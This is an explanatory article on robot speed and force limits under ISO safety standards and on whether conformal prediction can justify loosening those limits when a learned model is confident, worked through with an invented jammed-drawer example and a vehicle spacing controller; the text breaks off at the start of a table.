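# Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction as a condition for loosening robot speed and force limits

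## Robot speed and force limits and the proposal to loosen them when a model is confident

A robot that works within reach of people has limits on how fast it may move, how close it may come and how hard it may press. Engineers set these limits for the worst case, such as someone stepping forward without warning or a hand getting caught between the arm and a table. Worst cases are rare, so most of the time the robot is slower and weaker than the situation requires. One proposal is to loosen a limit only while a learned model (a program trained on data, such as a neural network that predicts where a person will move) is confident, and only in situations that resemble its test data. Engineers could use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set how much confidence is enough.

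The proposal is most appealing in private homes, where rooms are small and nobody can fence off the robot, but a guarantee based on past data is also hardest to maintain there.

### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. Sensors track the gap, and the robot slows or halts once the gap falls below a protective distance. ISO/TS 15066, a specification on collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, defines that distance as a sum of six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* writes as follows:

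Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Sensing and control together take 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.5 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | distance the person covers until the robot stands still | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Sr | distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
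| Ss | distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.25 m |
| C | margin for a person's reach into the monitored area | 0.20 m |
| Zd | error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Zr | error in the robot's own position | 0.0001 m |
| Sp | protective distance | about 1.56 m |

The numbers are illustrative, though 1.6 m/s is the walking speed that designers conventionally assume when nobody measures the person's actual speed. The value for the robot's position error comes from *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, which gives it as typically 0.1 mm and treats it as negligible. The same paper rewrites the formula in speeds and times, which shows where the distance comes from. Of the 1.56 metres, 0.96 allow for the person walking towards the robot, which usually does not happen.

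If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s with the same braking force, it stops in an eighth of a second and the sum of the distances falls to about 0.65 m.

All this depends on knowing where the person is. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the monitoring as a function of external observer systems, whose sensors are built into the robot's work area. A factory can install such sensors permanently, but a home robot would presumably have to carry its own, and furniture could block their view.

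### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting assumes that robot and person will touch, and caps the robot's speed and force so that the contact does not injure. Whether contact injures depends largely on whether the body part can move away. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a hand or an arm that cannot escape, from transient contact, in which the robot only pushes a body part that is free to recoil.

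ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a clamped upper arm to 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg load. The limit is 140 newtons for the hand and fingers and 65 for the face. When contact is brief, the specification doubles the limits for the arm and hand but allows no increase for the face. Separate pressure limits apply to edges and points, which concentrate a small force on a small patch of skin.

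A force limit becomes a speed limit through a spring model of the body. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, give it as

v ≤ (Fmax / √k) × √(1/mR + 1/mH)

where Fmax is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body region, mR the mass of the robot as felt at the point of contact and mH the mass of the body part. A clamped arm cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy one and the term 1/mH vanishes. With their example values, a robot mass of 14 kg and a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre, the permitted speed is 0.23 m/s. If the arm hangs free, the doubled limit and the specification's figure of 3 kg for an upper arm bring the permitted speed to about 1.1 m/s.

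That difference of nearly a factor of five depends on whether there is something solid behind the person. A designer who cannot know this must assume that there is. A camera and a learned model could often detect it, which is one reason a conditional limit remains attractive.

### Safety-rated functions and dangerous failures

Engineers call a function safety-rated when they can show, through analysis and testing of its hardware and software, that the rate at which it fails to protect people is within a stated limit. Spotting people nearly every time is not enough to make a camera safety-rated.

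A safety function's dangerous failure rate, or PFHD, is the average probability per hour of a failure that leaves it unable to provide protection. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance levels for these functions from a (weakest) to e. Performance level d (PL d) means a PFHD between one in ten million and one in a million. If ten thousand home robots each ran a thousand hours a year, a given function at PL d would have between one and ten dangerous failures a year across the fleet, and not all of those would hurt anyone.

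According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard assigns performance level (PL) d by default to the protective stop and to the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 mm/s. The emergency stop needs only PL c. Designers may use other levels if they do a fuller risk assessment, and the standard creates a class of very weak robots for which PL b is usually enough.

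These requirements affect the distance formula. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction times and position errors must include worst-case execution times and the effects of hardware faults. If a neural network usually finds the person in 40 milliseconds but can take 400, the formula must use 400. In the example above, with robot and person closing at 2.6 m/s, the extra 0.36 seconds would add more than 90 cm to the protective distance.

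### Factory standards and home standards

The figures so far all come from factory practice, which ISO 10218 governs. Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot as installed for a particular job. ISO (2025) moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. The separation distance is now in a normative annex, which binds anyone who claims to comply, while the contact limits are in an informative one. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission published references to both parts in the EU's Official Journal, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

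Neither part of ISO 10218 applies to households. The scope of ISO 10218-1:2025, as listed by the American National Standards Institute, excludes service robots and consumer products, "as this is household use to which the public can have access". The second part repeats the exclusion and also excludes any place open to the public or to non-working adults. A maker of home robots can borrow the formulas, and there is no obvious better place to start, but complying with ISO 10218 would not establish that the product is safe at home.

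ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a standard for home robots. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots but excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h. Its replacement will cover service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and its catalogue page still listed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already calls the revision EN ISO 13482:2026 in its webinar announcement *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so publication may be near.

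The revision probably won't settle how fast a robot may move beside a child. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment has clauses on collisions, speed control, force control and autonomous decisions, and a normative annex on the performance of safety functions. But its list of annexes includes no equivalent of the factory standard's tables of contact limits by body region. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, complains more broadly that the revision acknowledges hazards arising from how people and robots react to each other but lacks binding criteria and test methods for them. The draft does have verification subclauses for most of its hazards, including collisions. Lee's point about scope is harder to answer. Designers of industrial robots can usually limit the task, the workspace and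 the people involved, whereas Lee describes children, visitors, pets and clutter as "the baseline" in a home.

Two other documents are marginally relevant. The North American standard UL 3300 (UL, 2025) covers service, education and entertainment robots but not robots that treat or move people at home. ISO also has a working draft (25874) of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

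### What the limits cost

Lucci and colleagues note that the UR5, a widely used collaborative arm, satisfies the force limits below 0.25 m/s, although it can reach 1 m/s. Every movement at the reduced speed takes four times as long as at full speed. An arm emptying a dishwasher of forty items, each a metre from its cupboard, would move its hand 80 metres there and back. Excluding grasping, this would take 80 seconds at full speed and over five minutes at the reduced speed.

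Slowness is tolerable if the household is asleep or out. A more serious problem is that the limits rule out some tasks altogether while somebody is around. A protective distance of 1.56 m does not fit across a kitchen aisle 1.2 m wide, so an arm that relied on distance alone could not work there at full speed with a person opposite. A knife pressed hard enough to cut a carrot exceeds the pressure limits. A robot capped at 140 newtons to protect fingers cannot free a drawer that needs 200, even when both of the owner's hands are visibly around a cup of tea. Added weight has a smaller effect, because the permitted speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the mass. Adding a 5 kg pot to the 14 kg of the earlier example lowers the clamped-arm speed from 0.23 to 0.20 m/s.

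Some of this loss is recoverable without learned confidence. The robot need not stop before contact if it can always slow to a harmless speed by then, so Lucci and colleagues add the speed that the distance permits to the speed that the force limit permits. They tested this rule on a two-armed ABB YuMi robot facing a person who worked in the same space. The robot's mean speed towards the person was 20% higher than under distance monitoring and 460% higher than under force limiting.

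The YuMi already meets the real force limits at full speed, so the researchers cut those limits to a tenth of their nominal values to make them constrain the robot. The second figure therefore doesn't measure how much force limits slow a robot in practice. The cut probably also understates the combined rule's gain over distance monitoring, because it shrank the allowance that the rule adds. The implementation also assumed that the person stands still or moves slowly, and whether that is true is much of what people would want a home robot to determine for itself.

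### The gate and its two errors

A gate is a rule that determines, from a measure of uncertainty, whether a robot may run under a looser limit. The looser limit applies while the gate is open. When the gate closes, the robot returns to its fallback limit, which is the conservative speed, distance or force limit that would apply without a gate.

In the earlier example of the arm moving at 1 m/s, suppose a learned model predicts that the person at the counter will approach at no more than 0.3 m/s in the next moment. The person's share of the protective distance drops from 0.96 to 0.18 m, and the whole distance halves from 1.56 to 0.78 m. If the person then hears the doorbell, turns, and walks straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s from just beyond the shortened distance, they collide after about a third of a second, even if reach and sensing error use up none of the margins allowed for them. The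 arm is still moving at about 0.56 m/s, more than twice the 250 mm/s ceiling for reduced speed. At the original distance, it would have stopped in time.

A false opening occurs when the gate loosens the limit in a situation that needs the stricter one. A false closing occurs when the gate keeps the strict limit although the looser one would have been safe. The robot then works as slowly as it does today, and the owner waits. An arm that keeps slowing to a crawl for no visible reason will annoy people, and annoyed people look for a way to switch the gate off. But the loss from each false closing is limited to what the household already puts up with, while the loss from a false opening can be greater.

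Many robots use uncertainty to become more careful than their limits require, for example by pausing to ask for help. If such a robot misses a warning sign, it still stays within a limit that its designers had accepted as safe. A gate that loosens the limits when a model is confident removes that protection while it does so. A person's safety then depends on the gate's output being right, so the gate performs part of a safety function.

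Most machine-learning researchers would consider a gate very good if it re-checked once a minute and opened falsely in one check out of a thousand. Yet it would produce 0.06 false openings an hour, 60,000 times the upper bound on PFHD for PL d. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, because PFHD counts failures of a safety function and a false opening can come from equipment that works exactly as designed, but this distinction makes little difference to the person in front of the arm.

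### Signals a gate can read

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. An image classifier typically attaches a probability to each answer, such as 97% that the shape beside the table is a chair. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit the training data, but nothing in the process forces them to fall when the shape is something absent from that data, so the classifier may also label a crouching child a chair with 97% confidence.

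An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different portions of the data. If five of them predict where a person's hand will be in half a second and the predictions lie within 2 cm of each other, the gate might open; if they scatter over 20 cm, it should stay closed. The scatter is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge rather than from randomness in the world. When a person chooses between two cupboards on a whim, the choice is random, and five well-trained models may all predict even odds. The predictions are more likely to diverge for a person on crutches if the training data included nobody on crutches. But models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their predictions may agree and still be wrong.

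Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores the input rather than the prediction, based on how much the input differs from the training data. A common method compares the network's internal representation of the current image with those of the training images and uses the distance to the nearest ones as the score. This score measures resemblance rather than danger, so new wallpaper can raise it and needlessly prevent the limits from being loosened, while a toddler half hidden behind an ordinary sofa may barely change it.

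None of these signals comes with a threshold. Developers cannot tell from a scatter of 6 cm or a confidence of 97% alone whether a faster arm is acceptable, and if they pick a cut-off by feel, they are still guessing. With conformal prediction, they run the model on held-out examples, record how badly it missed on each, and use those errors to set a threshold or an error margin that keeps misses below a chosen rate, provided that later cases are like the held-out ones.

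## What a coverage guarantee promises, worked through with a stuck drawer

The miss rate in a conformal guarantee is a share of cases, and how well the guarantee protects someone near a robot depends on which cases are included. The example in this section uses standard statistics, but the robot, the drawer and all the measurements are invented.

A home robot tries to open a jammed kitchen drawer. Its fallback limit of 140 newtons is not enough to free the drawer. A pull of 220 newtons probably would be, but the arm would still be pulling when the drawer gave way, and it would lurch backwards before the controller could stop it. The designers consider a lurch under 10 cm harmless because the robot always keeps that much space clear behind its arm. Their gate's single rule is therefore that the robot may pull with 220 newtons only if an upper bound on the lurch is under 10 cm.

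A learned model uses a camera image and the drawer's response to a gentle tug to predict how far the arm will lurch. When it predicts 5 cm, the arm may lurch 4 cm or 14 cm, so the designers need to add a margin to the prediction.

### From 999 pulls to a bound

The simplest way to get that margin is split conformal prediction, which trains the model on one set of data and measures its errors on another. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) credits the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. For the drawer, it has four steps.

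1. The designers train the model on one set of recorded pulls and then leave it unchanged.
2. In a laboratory with nobody near the arm, they pull 999 other jammed drawers with the full 220 newtons. These pulls are the calibration set. For each one they subtract the predicted lurch from the measured lurch, and the difference is the nonconformity score. A score of 2 cm means that the arm lurched 2 cm further than predicted.
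3. They sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 3.2 cm.
4. For each new drawer, the robot adds 3.2 cm to the model's prediction and uses the sum as its upper bound.

If the model predicts 5.1 cm, the bound is 8.3 cm and the gate opens. If it predicts 7.4 cm, the bound is 10.6 cm, and the robot stays at 140 newtons and asks its owner for help. So the gate opens for every prediction below 6.8 cm.

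The number 950 comes from a general formula. With n calibration cases and a miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. The added 1 stands for the new case.

Suppose the robot pulls a new drawer and we rank its score together with the 999 calibration scores. If the new pull is of the same kind as the calibration pulls, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (smallest) to 1,000 (largest). It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the 50 ranks from 951 to 1,000, so the chance of a miss is 5%. Ties between scores can only lower that chance. The 949th score is closer to 95% of 999, but using it as the threshold would leave 51 ranks and a miss rate of 5.1%.

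"Of the same kind" here means that the thousand pulls are exchangeable, so shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Someone given the thousand results without labels would then have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking out the new one. Pulls on drawers sampled independently from a single population are exchangeable. If the laboratory calibrates on new drawers with steel rails and the customer has old wooden ones, the pulls are not exchangeable and the argument no longer holds.

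The ranking argument holds even if the model is poor. With a useless model, the 950th score might be 15 cm. The bound would still hold 95% of the time, but it would never be under 10 cm, so the gate would never open. However, the argument fails if the calibration pulls played any part in building the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise in which a developer has two finished models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. That choice alone voids the guarantee, even if all the data are exchangeable, because it favours the model whose calibration errors happened to be small.

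The guarantee also doesn't limit how large a miss can be. If the bound is 8.3 cm, a lurch of 8.4 cm and a lurch of half a metre each count as one miss.

What the designers have now is "95% coverage", and there are at least four things they might mean by it.

| Reading of "95%" | Cases that count | What the 999 pulls support |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | all new pulls, averaged over every calibration set the laboratory might have drawn | at least 95% |
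| Coverage for one calibration set | all new pulls, with the margin fixed at 3.2 cm | most likely between 93.6% and 96.3% |
| Situation-conditional coverage | only drawers exactly like this one | no useful bound without further assumptions |
| Gate-conditional coverage | only pulls for which the gate is open | at least 75%, if the gate opens for a fifth of all pulls |

### One calibration set for every robot

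Marginal coverage is an average over every source of chance, including which drawers end up in the calibration set. If a thousand laboratories each pulled 999 drawers, computed their own margin and tried it on one new drawer, the bound would hold in about 950 of them. A manufacturer, by contrast, computes one margin from one calibration set and uses it in every robot it sells.

If the laboratory happened to pick unusually predictable drawers, 3.2 cm is too small in every home at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that results for different new cases are positively dependent when they share a calibration set, so the effect of an unlucky set does not average out over a fleet.

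The likely size of this error is known if the pulls are independent draws from one population and no two scores are equal. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so one can treat the scores as 999 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The margin's true coverage is then the 950th smallest of those numbers, which follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. About 19 in 20 calibration sets give a true coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%, and nearly half give less than 95%.

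Marginal coverage does not show this spread. With only 19 calibration pulls, the formula selects the largest of the 19 scores and marginal coverage is again 95%, but about one in seven such calibration sets gives a true coverage below 90%. A paper that reports "95% coverage guaranteed" without the size of the calibration set therefore omits information a safety engineer would need.

The designers can be more certain of their coverage if they use a slightly higher score as the threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes the same spread with the binomial distribution, and the designers can use its formula to choose the score. To be 95% confident that their own calibration set gives at least 95% coverage, they should take the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th. The change is modest, but it gives that confidence only if the pulls are independent,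 which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If the laboratory pulled 50 drawers about 20 times each, it has far less information than 999 different drawers would give, and the true coverage can be much further from 95%.

### A guarantee for this drawer

The owner presumably cares more about this one drawer, with its warped front and load of pans, than about drawers in general. Error rates for particular cases can differ greatly from the average. Vovk describes a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error.

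Ideally the bound would hold with 95% probability in every situation. Lei and Wasserman showed that this is impossible without assumptions about the data, and Vovk proved a version of their result for conformal prediction. The result applies to situations that vary continuously, so that no exact combination of friction, weight and camera image has a positive probability of recurring. If a method covers the truth with probability at least 95% in each such situation, whatever the population of drawers, then its upper bound on the lurch must be infinite at least 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this is true even for well-behaved populations.

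The proof works by changing the population very slightly. Suppose that one drawer in a million matches the owner's drawer in every respect the robot can measure, but throws the arm back by two metres. Under the guarantee, the bound for this drawer must be at least two metres 95% of the time in the changed population. But a calibration set of 999 pulls has a 99.9% chance of containing no such drawer, so the method nearly always receives the same data as it would from the original population. It must therefore give a bound of two metres or more at least 94.9% of the time in the original population too. The figure approaches 95% as the freak drawer becomes rarer, and the same reasoning works for twenty metres or two hundred.

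*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes this as a conflict between three aims: making no assumptions about the data, giving a guarantee that holds for a finite sample, and covering every situation at the chosen rate. Its method weakens the third aim. The designers name groups in advance, such as drawers with wooden runners or drawers heavier than 5 kg, and the method guarantees coverage within each group, even if the groups overlap.

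For rare groups, the bound can be far too wide. With 999 calibration pulls and five groups, the formula that Gibbs and colleagues give for the simpler version of their method puts coverage between 95% and 97% for a group that contains a quarter of all pulls. For a group that contains 2% of them, the upper figure exceeds 100%, so the formula doesn't limit how wide the bound can be. The method also cannot help with warped drawers unless someone has defined them as a group.

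Designers could also ask for coverage in every region that contains at least some minimum share of cases, without naming the regions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Barber, Candès and two colleagues, examined this goal. According to the summary of their result in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024), ordinary methods can meet the goal, but only trivially. Designers would have to demand a much lower miss rate everywhere.

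### When the gate is open

Unlike someone who wants a guarantee for every situation, the designers know which region matters, because the robot pulls hard only when the gate is open.

Suppose they test the 3.2 cm margin on 10,000 more drawers. They pull every drawer with 220 newtons, regardless of the gate's output, so that they can measure every lurch.

| Gate | Pulls | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
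| Open | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Closed | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The bound holds for 95% of all pulls, as intended, but it fails in 15% of the pulls that the robot would carry out in a home. The 200 misses with the gate closed would harm nobody, because the robot would have stayed at 140 newtons.

A gap like this arises easily because the gate opens when the prediction is low. A prediction can be low because the drawer is easy to open or because the model fails to account for something, such as swollen wood that grips only at the very front and then lets go all at once. The gate opens for both kinds of drawer, so the model's underestimates are concentrated among the cases where it opens.

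Marginal coverage does set a limit on how bad this can get. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(miss | open) = P(miss and open) / P(open) ≤ P(miss) / P(open)

because the pulls that are both open and missed cannot outnumber the missed pulls. The miss rate among open cases is therefore at most the overall miss rate divided by the share of open cases. In the example this is 5% / 20% = 25%, which would occur if all 500 misses fell among the 2,000 open pulls. If the gate opens in 5% of cases or fewer, the limit reaches 100% and marginal coverage implies nothing at all about the open cases. So a cautious gate that rarely opens has the weakest guarantee each time it does, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

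In this example, an opening is false if the lurch reaches 10 cm. Every false opening is a miss, because the gate opens only for bounds under 10 cm, so the test contains at most 300 false openings. Some misses are harmless, such as a 7.5 cm lurch when the bound was 7 cm. Marginal coverage also keeps false openings below 5% of all attempts, on average, but those attempts include thousands in which the gate stayed closed and a false opening was impossible.

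Gaps in real data can be larger than the invented ones. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) cite an earlier analysis of a drug discovery dataset with a nominal miss rate of 1%. More than 30% of the predictions were wrong among the compounds that conformal prediction marked as active, which are the ones a chemist would want to pursue. If the overall miss rate was 1%, these compounds made up no more than about 3% of the total, by the limit derived above.

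The error can also go the other way. In Jin and Ren's drug experiments, standard conformal prediction covered the compounds with the highest predicted activity too often under one nonconformity score and too rarely under another. A developer cannot infer the direction of the error from overall coverage, so they have to measure coverage on the open cases.

### Calibrating on the open cases

The crude fix is to require a lower miss rate across all pulls. If the gate opens for a fifth of them, an overall miss rate of 1% keeps the rate among open cases at or below 5%. The designers would then use the 990th smallest score instead of the 950th, but this widens the margin, so the gate opens less often. If the share of open cases falls from 20% to 12%, the miss rate among them could be as high as 1% / 12%, or 8.3%, and the designers have to lower the overall rate again.

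A better repair is to calibrate only on cases that the gate lets through. Suppose the designers decide, before looking at the calibration set, that the gate will open for every prediction below 6 cm. Of the 999 calibration pulls, 199 meet this condition. The designers set the other 800 aside and take the 190th smallest of the 199 scores. The ranking argument now applies within the open cases, so a new open pull is equally likely to take any of 200 ranks, and 10 of those are misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any division of the cases that the developer fixes in advance. Researchers have used a similar idea to certify a learned safety filter only where its predictions are trusted.

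With the smaller sample, the standard deviation of the true coverage rises from 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The margin will probably grow too, because underestimates are more common among the open cases. Suppose it grows to 4.7 cm.

The gate is open at a prediction of 5.8 cm, even though the bound is then 10.5 cm, above the 10 cm threshold. If the designers close the gate for all predictions above 5.3 cm, they change which cases are open, and the 95% guarantee applied only to the old selection. They can lower the cut-off and calibrate again on fresh pulls, but the new bounds could still exceed 10 cm for some open cases.

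For a gate with only a yes-or-no output, skipping the bound may be simpler. The designers can tune the gate on one set of pulls and count false openings in another. This is an ordinary hold-out test, and Vovk notes that several researchers have found its error estimates surprisingly hard to beat. A conformal bound is more useful when the robot needs the number itself, for example to work out how much space to leave behind its arm.

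### A gate that depends on its own calibration data

The original gate is harder to repair than one with a cut-off fixed in advance. Its cut-off of 6.8 cm is 10 cm minus the margin, and the margin comes from the 999 calibration scores. Each calibration pull therefore helped set the cut-off that determines whether that pull counts as open, but the new pull did not. So even if the calibration pulls and the new pull were exchangeable to begin with, they are no longer exchangeable when we look only at open cases.

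Selection-conditional conformal prediction deals with this asymmetry. Jin and Ren's method swaps the roles of the new pull and each calibration pull in turn, and checks whether the gate would still have opened. The calibration pulls that pass form a reference set, and the method computes the margin from their scores alone. The new lurch is still unknown, so the method has to repeat the check for every value the lurch might take.

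This is easier than it sounds for a gate like the drawer's, because swapping one pull moves the 950th smallest score by at most one place. The reference set is therefore nearly the same as the set of calibration pulls for which the gate opens. With 999 pulls, the correction is probably tiny. It could matter much more if the designers had tried dozens of cut-offs on the calibration set and kept the one that looked best. The method can handle that too, if they wrote down the procedure and its result does not depend on the order of the calibration pulls.

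Jin and Ren tested a gate of the same form on hospital records. They computed a preliminary upper bound on how long each patient would stay in intensive care, and selected the patients whose bound was below six days. They used 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and repeated the random split 500 times. At low nominal miss rates, the range that matters for safety, the standard bounds missed more often than the nominal rate among the selected patients. The corrected bounds missed at the nominal rate.

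The corrected bounds were also wider, which brings back the earlier problem. The drawer gate might open on a preliminary bound of 8.3 cm, and the correction might then raise that bound to 10.4 cm. Closing the gate at that point would be a second selection, which the guarantee does not cover. Jin and Ren deliberately separate selection from correction so that users can choose any selection rule.

Other statisticians choose the cases and build the bounds together. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, build on a framework by Gazin and colleagues in which the analyst acts only on sufficiently informative predictions, such as those that exclude certain values. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) likewise requires every reported prediction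 to be informative. An upper bound under 10 cm would qualify as informative, so these methods seem to offer the combination that a gate needs.

However, these methods control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of misses among the cases selected from a batch. That suits a chemist who screens thousands of compounds at once. A robot usually faces one drawer at a time, and Jin and Ren show that for a single case the false coverage rate is the probability that the case is both selected and missed. Ordinary conformal prediction already keeps this probability below 5%. The robot would gain little from such a method unless it could somehow treat a year's drawers as one batch.

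A home robot opens drawers one after another, and a sensible gate might depend on earlier outcomes, for instance by staying closed for a week after a bad lurch. The order of past cases then matters, which Jin and Ren's method does not allow. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, extend the swapping idea to whole sequences. Their method randomly reorders the past cases and the new one many times, then computes the bound using only the orderings in which the gate would have made the same decision. Earlier methods for sequences with an exact guarantee allowed the gate to depend on past decisions but not on past outcomes, and they sometimes produced infinitely wide bounds. Zheng and Jin report that their method produces such bounds less often in simulations and tests on drug data.

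Their guarantee holds for any selection rule, but it still requires exchangeability and the true outcome of every past case. A robot with a gate does not have all of those outcomes. When the gate stays closed, the robot never pulls with 220 newtons, so there is no record of how far the arm would have lurched. Outcomes are therefore missing for exactly the drawers that looked dangerous. A manufacturer can collect them in a laboratory, as in this example, but not safely in somebody's kitchen.

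### What small rates cost

A miss rate of 5% is common in research papers but far too high for a robot that could hurt someone. Lower rates need more data. With n calibration scores, the threshold's position in the ranking, (1 − α)(n + 1), must not exceed n, because there is no score beyond the largest, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For a miss rate of one in a million, the designers need at least 999,999 calibration pulls. With fewer, the method returns an infinite bound, so the gate never opens.

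At one pull a minute, day and night, 999,999 pulls take 694 days. If the rate must hold among the cases where the gate opens, and it opens for one drawer in five, the laboratory needs about five million pulls, which would take about nine and a half years. Even then, the margin is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single odd drawer or faulty sensor reading could determine it.

This is still only marginal coverage. With 999,999 calibration pulls, there is a 37% chance that the resulting margin's true miss rate is above one in a million. The designers need about three million pulls to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that.

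The same factor of three appears in the hold-out test. Suppose the designers fix the gate, try it on n open cases and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. So 199 open pulls without a false opening support a rate of at most 1.5%, and 3,000 support a rate of at most 0.1%. A single false opening raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use.

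Conformal prediction can't get around these numbers. Its guarantee comes from counting ranks, and a thousand ranks are too few to establish what happens once in a million cases. The designers would need an assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the physics of the arm to claim more from the same data. For example, a mechanical stop that keeps the arm from moving back more than 10 cm would make the statistics unnecessary.

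### From decisions to hours

To compare these rates per decision with the hourly limits in safety standards, the designers have to know how often the robot decides.

Suppose the robot meets two jammed drawers in a 20-hour working week, or 0.1 an hour. The gate opens for a fifth of them, which gives 0.02 hard pulls an hour. At the 15% miss rate from the test, the bound fails about once every 333 working hours, or roughly every four months. To keep false openings below one per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, no more than one hard pull in 20,000 may follow a false opening. By the rule of three, the designers would need 60,000 test pulls with the gate open and no failures. Since the gate opens for one jammed drawer in five, they would have to test it on 300,000 of them.

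The drawer is an easy case because the robot rarely makes a decision. A gate that limits an arm's speed near people might make ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. With a miss rate of one in a million per decision, it would miss about once every 28 hours on average.

If the model is wrong about a person, it will probably stay wrong for a moment, so 20 misses over two seconds count as a single incident. If all misses came in runs of 20, there would be 0.0018 incidents an hour, which is still 1,800 times the limit for PL d.

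The same clustering weakens the calibration. At ten frames a second, an hour of recording contains 36,000 camera frames but perhaps only a few dozen different situations. If developers treat each frame as an independent case, they will greatly overestimate how much evidence they have. They can avoid this by scoring each episode, such as one person's walk through the kitchen, by its worst error. The miss rate is then per episode, which is easier to convert into a rate per hour. But 999 calibration episodes take much longer to record than 999 frames, which fill less than two minutes of video.

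## Replacing a worst-case value with an estimate in a vehicle spacing controller

A robot near a person and a lorry driving close behind another lorry must both keep enough distance to stop in time, and engineers normally calculate that distance from worst-case values. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), Groß, Adler and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the car-parts maker Bosch designed and simulated four ways to shorten the distance between vehicles with a learned estimate. Their study is an early and unusually explicit design for a gate, specifying which error is dangerous, how much uncertainty is acceptable and what the controller does when uncertainty exceeds that level.

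### Which error is dangerous

The controller keeps at least this gap between the two vehicles:

d = vF·ρ + ½·aF·ρ² + (vF + ρ·aF)² / (2·bF) − vL² / (2·bL)

Here vF and vL are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and aF is the acceleration it might still be applying during that time. The follower brakes at no less than bF and the leader at no more than bL. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. A negative result counts as zero.

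Tyre grip limits how hard the leader can brake, so its braking deceleration bL is at most 9.81 m/s² times the friction coefficient of the road. Without further information, designers have to assume the highest friction coefficient the leader could meet, which is 1.1 in the study.

Suppose both vehicles drive at 70 km/h. The follower could be accelerating at 2 m/s² during its 0.1-second reaction time. It then brakes at 6.4 m/s², a value consistent with the study's averages, and needs 32.1 m in total to stop. With a friction coefficient of 1.1, the leader needs 17.5 m, so the gap must be at least 14.6 m. If a learned model estimates the coefficient at 0.8, which is typical of dry asphalt, the leader should need 24.1 m, and a gap of 8.0 m is enough.

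If the friction is actually 1.1, the leader stops 6.6 m short of where the controller predicts, and the follower may hit it. Underestimating the friction is therefore dangerous, while overestimating it only makes the gap longer than necessary.

For the follower's own tyres, the danger is low friction rather than high. On snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.41, the leader would need 47 m to stop, and the formula would return a gap of zero unless the designers also lowered the follower's braking. Groß and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every quantity except the leader's friction is either measured perfectly or set to its worst case.

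### Four designs for handling uncertainty

Each design sits between the learned model and the component that calculates the gap. The designs differ in whether the model supplies a single value or a distribution, and whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation. The last column of the table applies each design to a robot that estimates how fast a person might approach.

| Design | Input | What it does | Robot example |
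|---|---|---|---|
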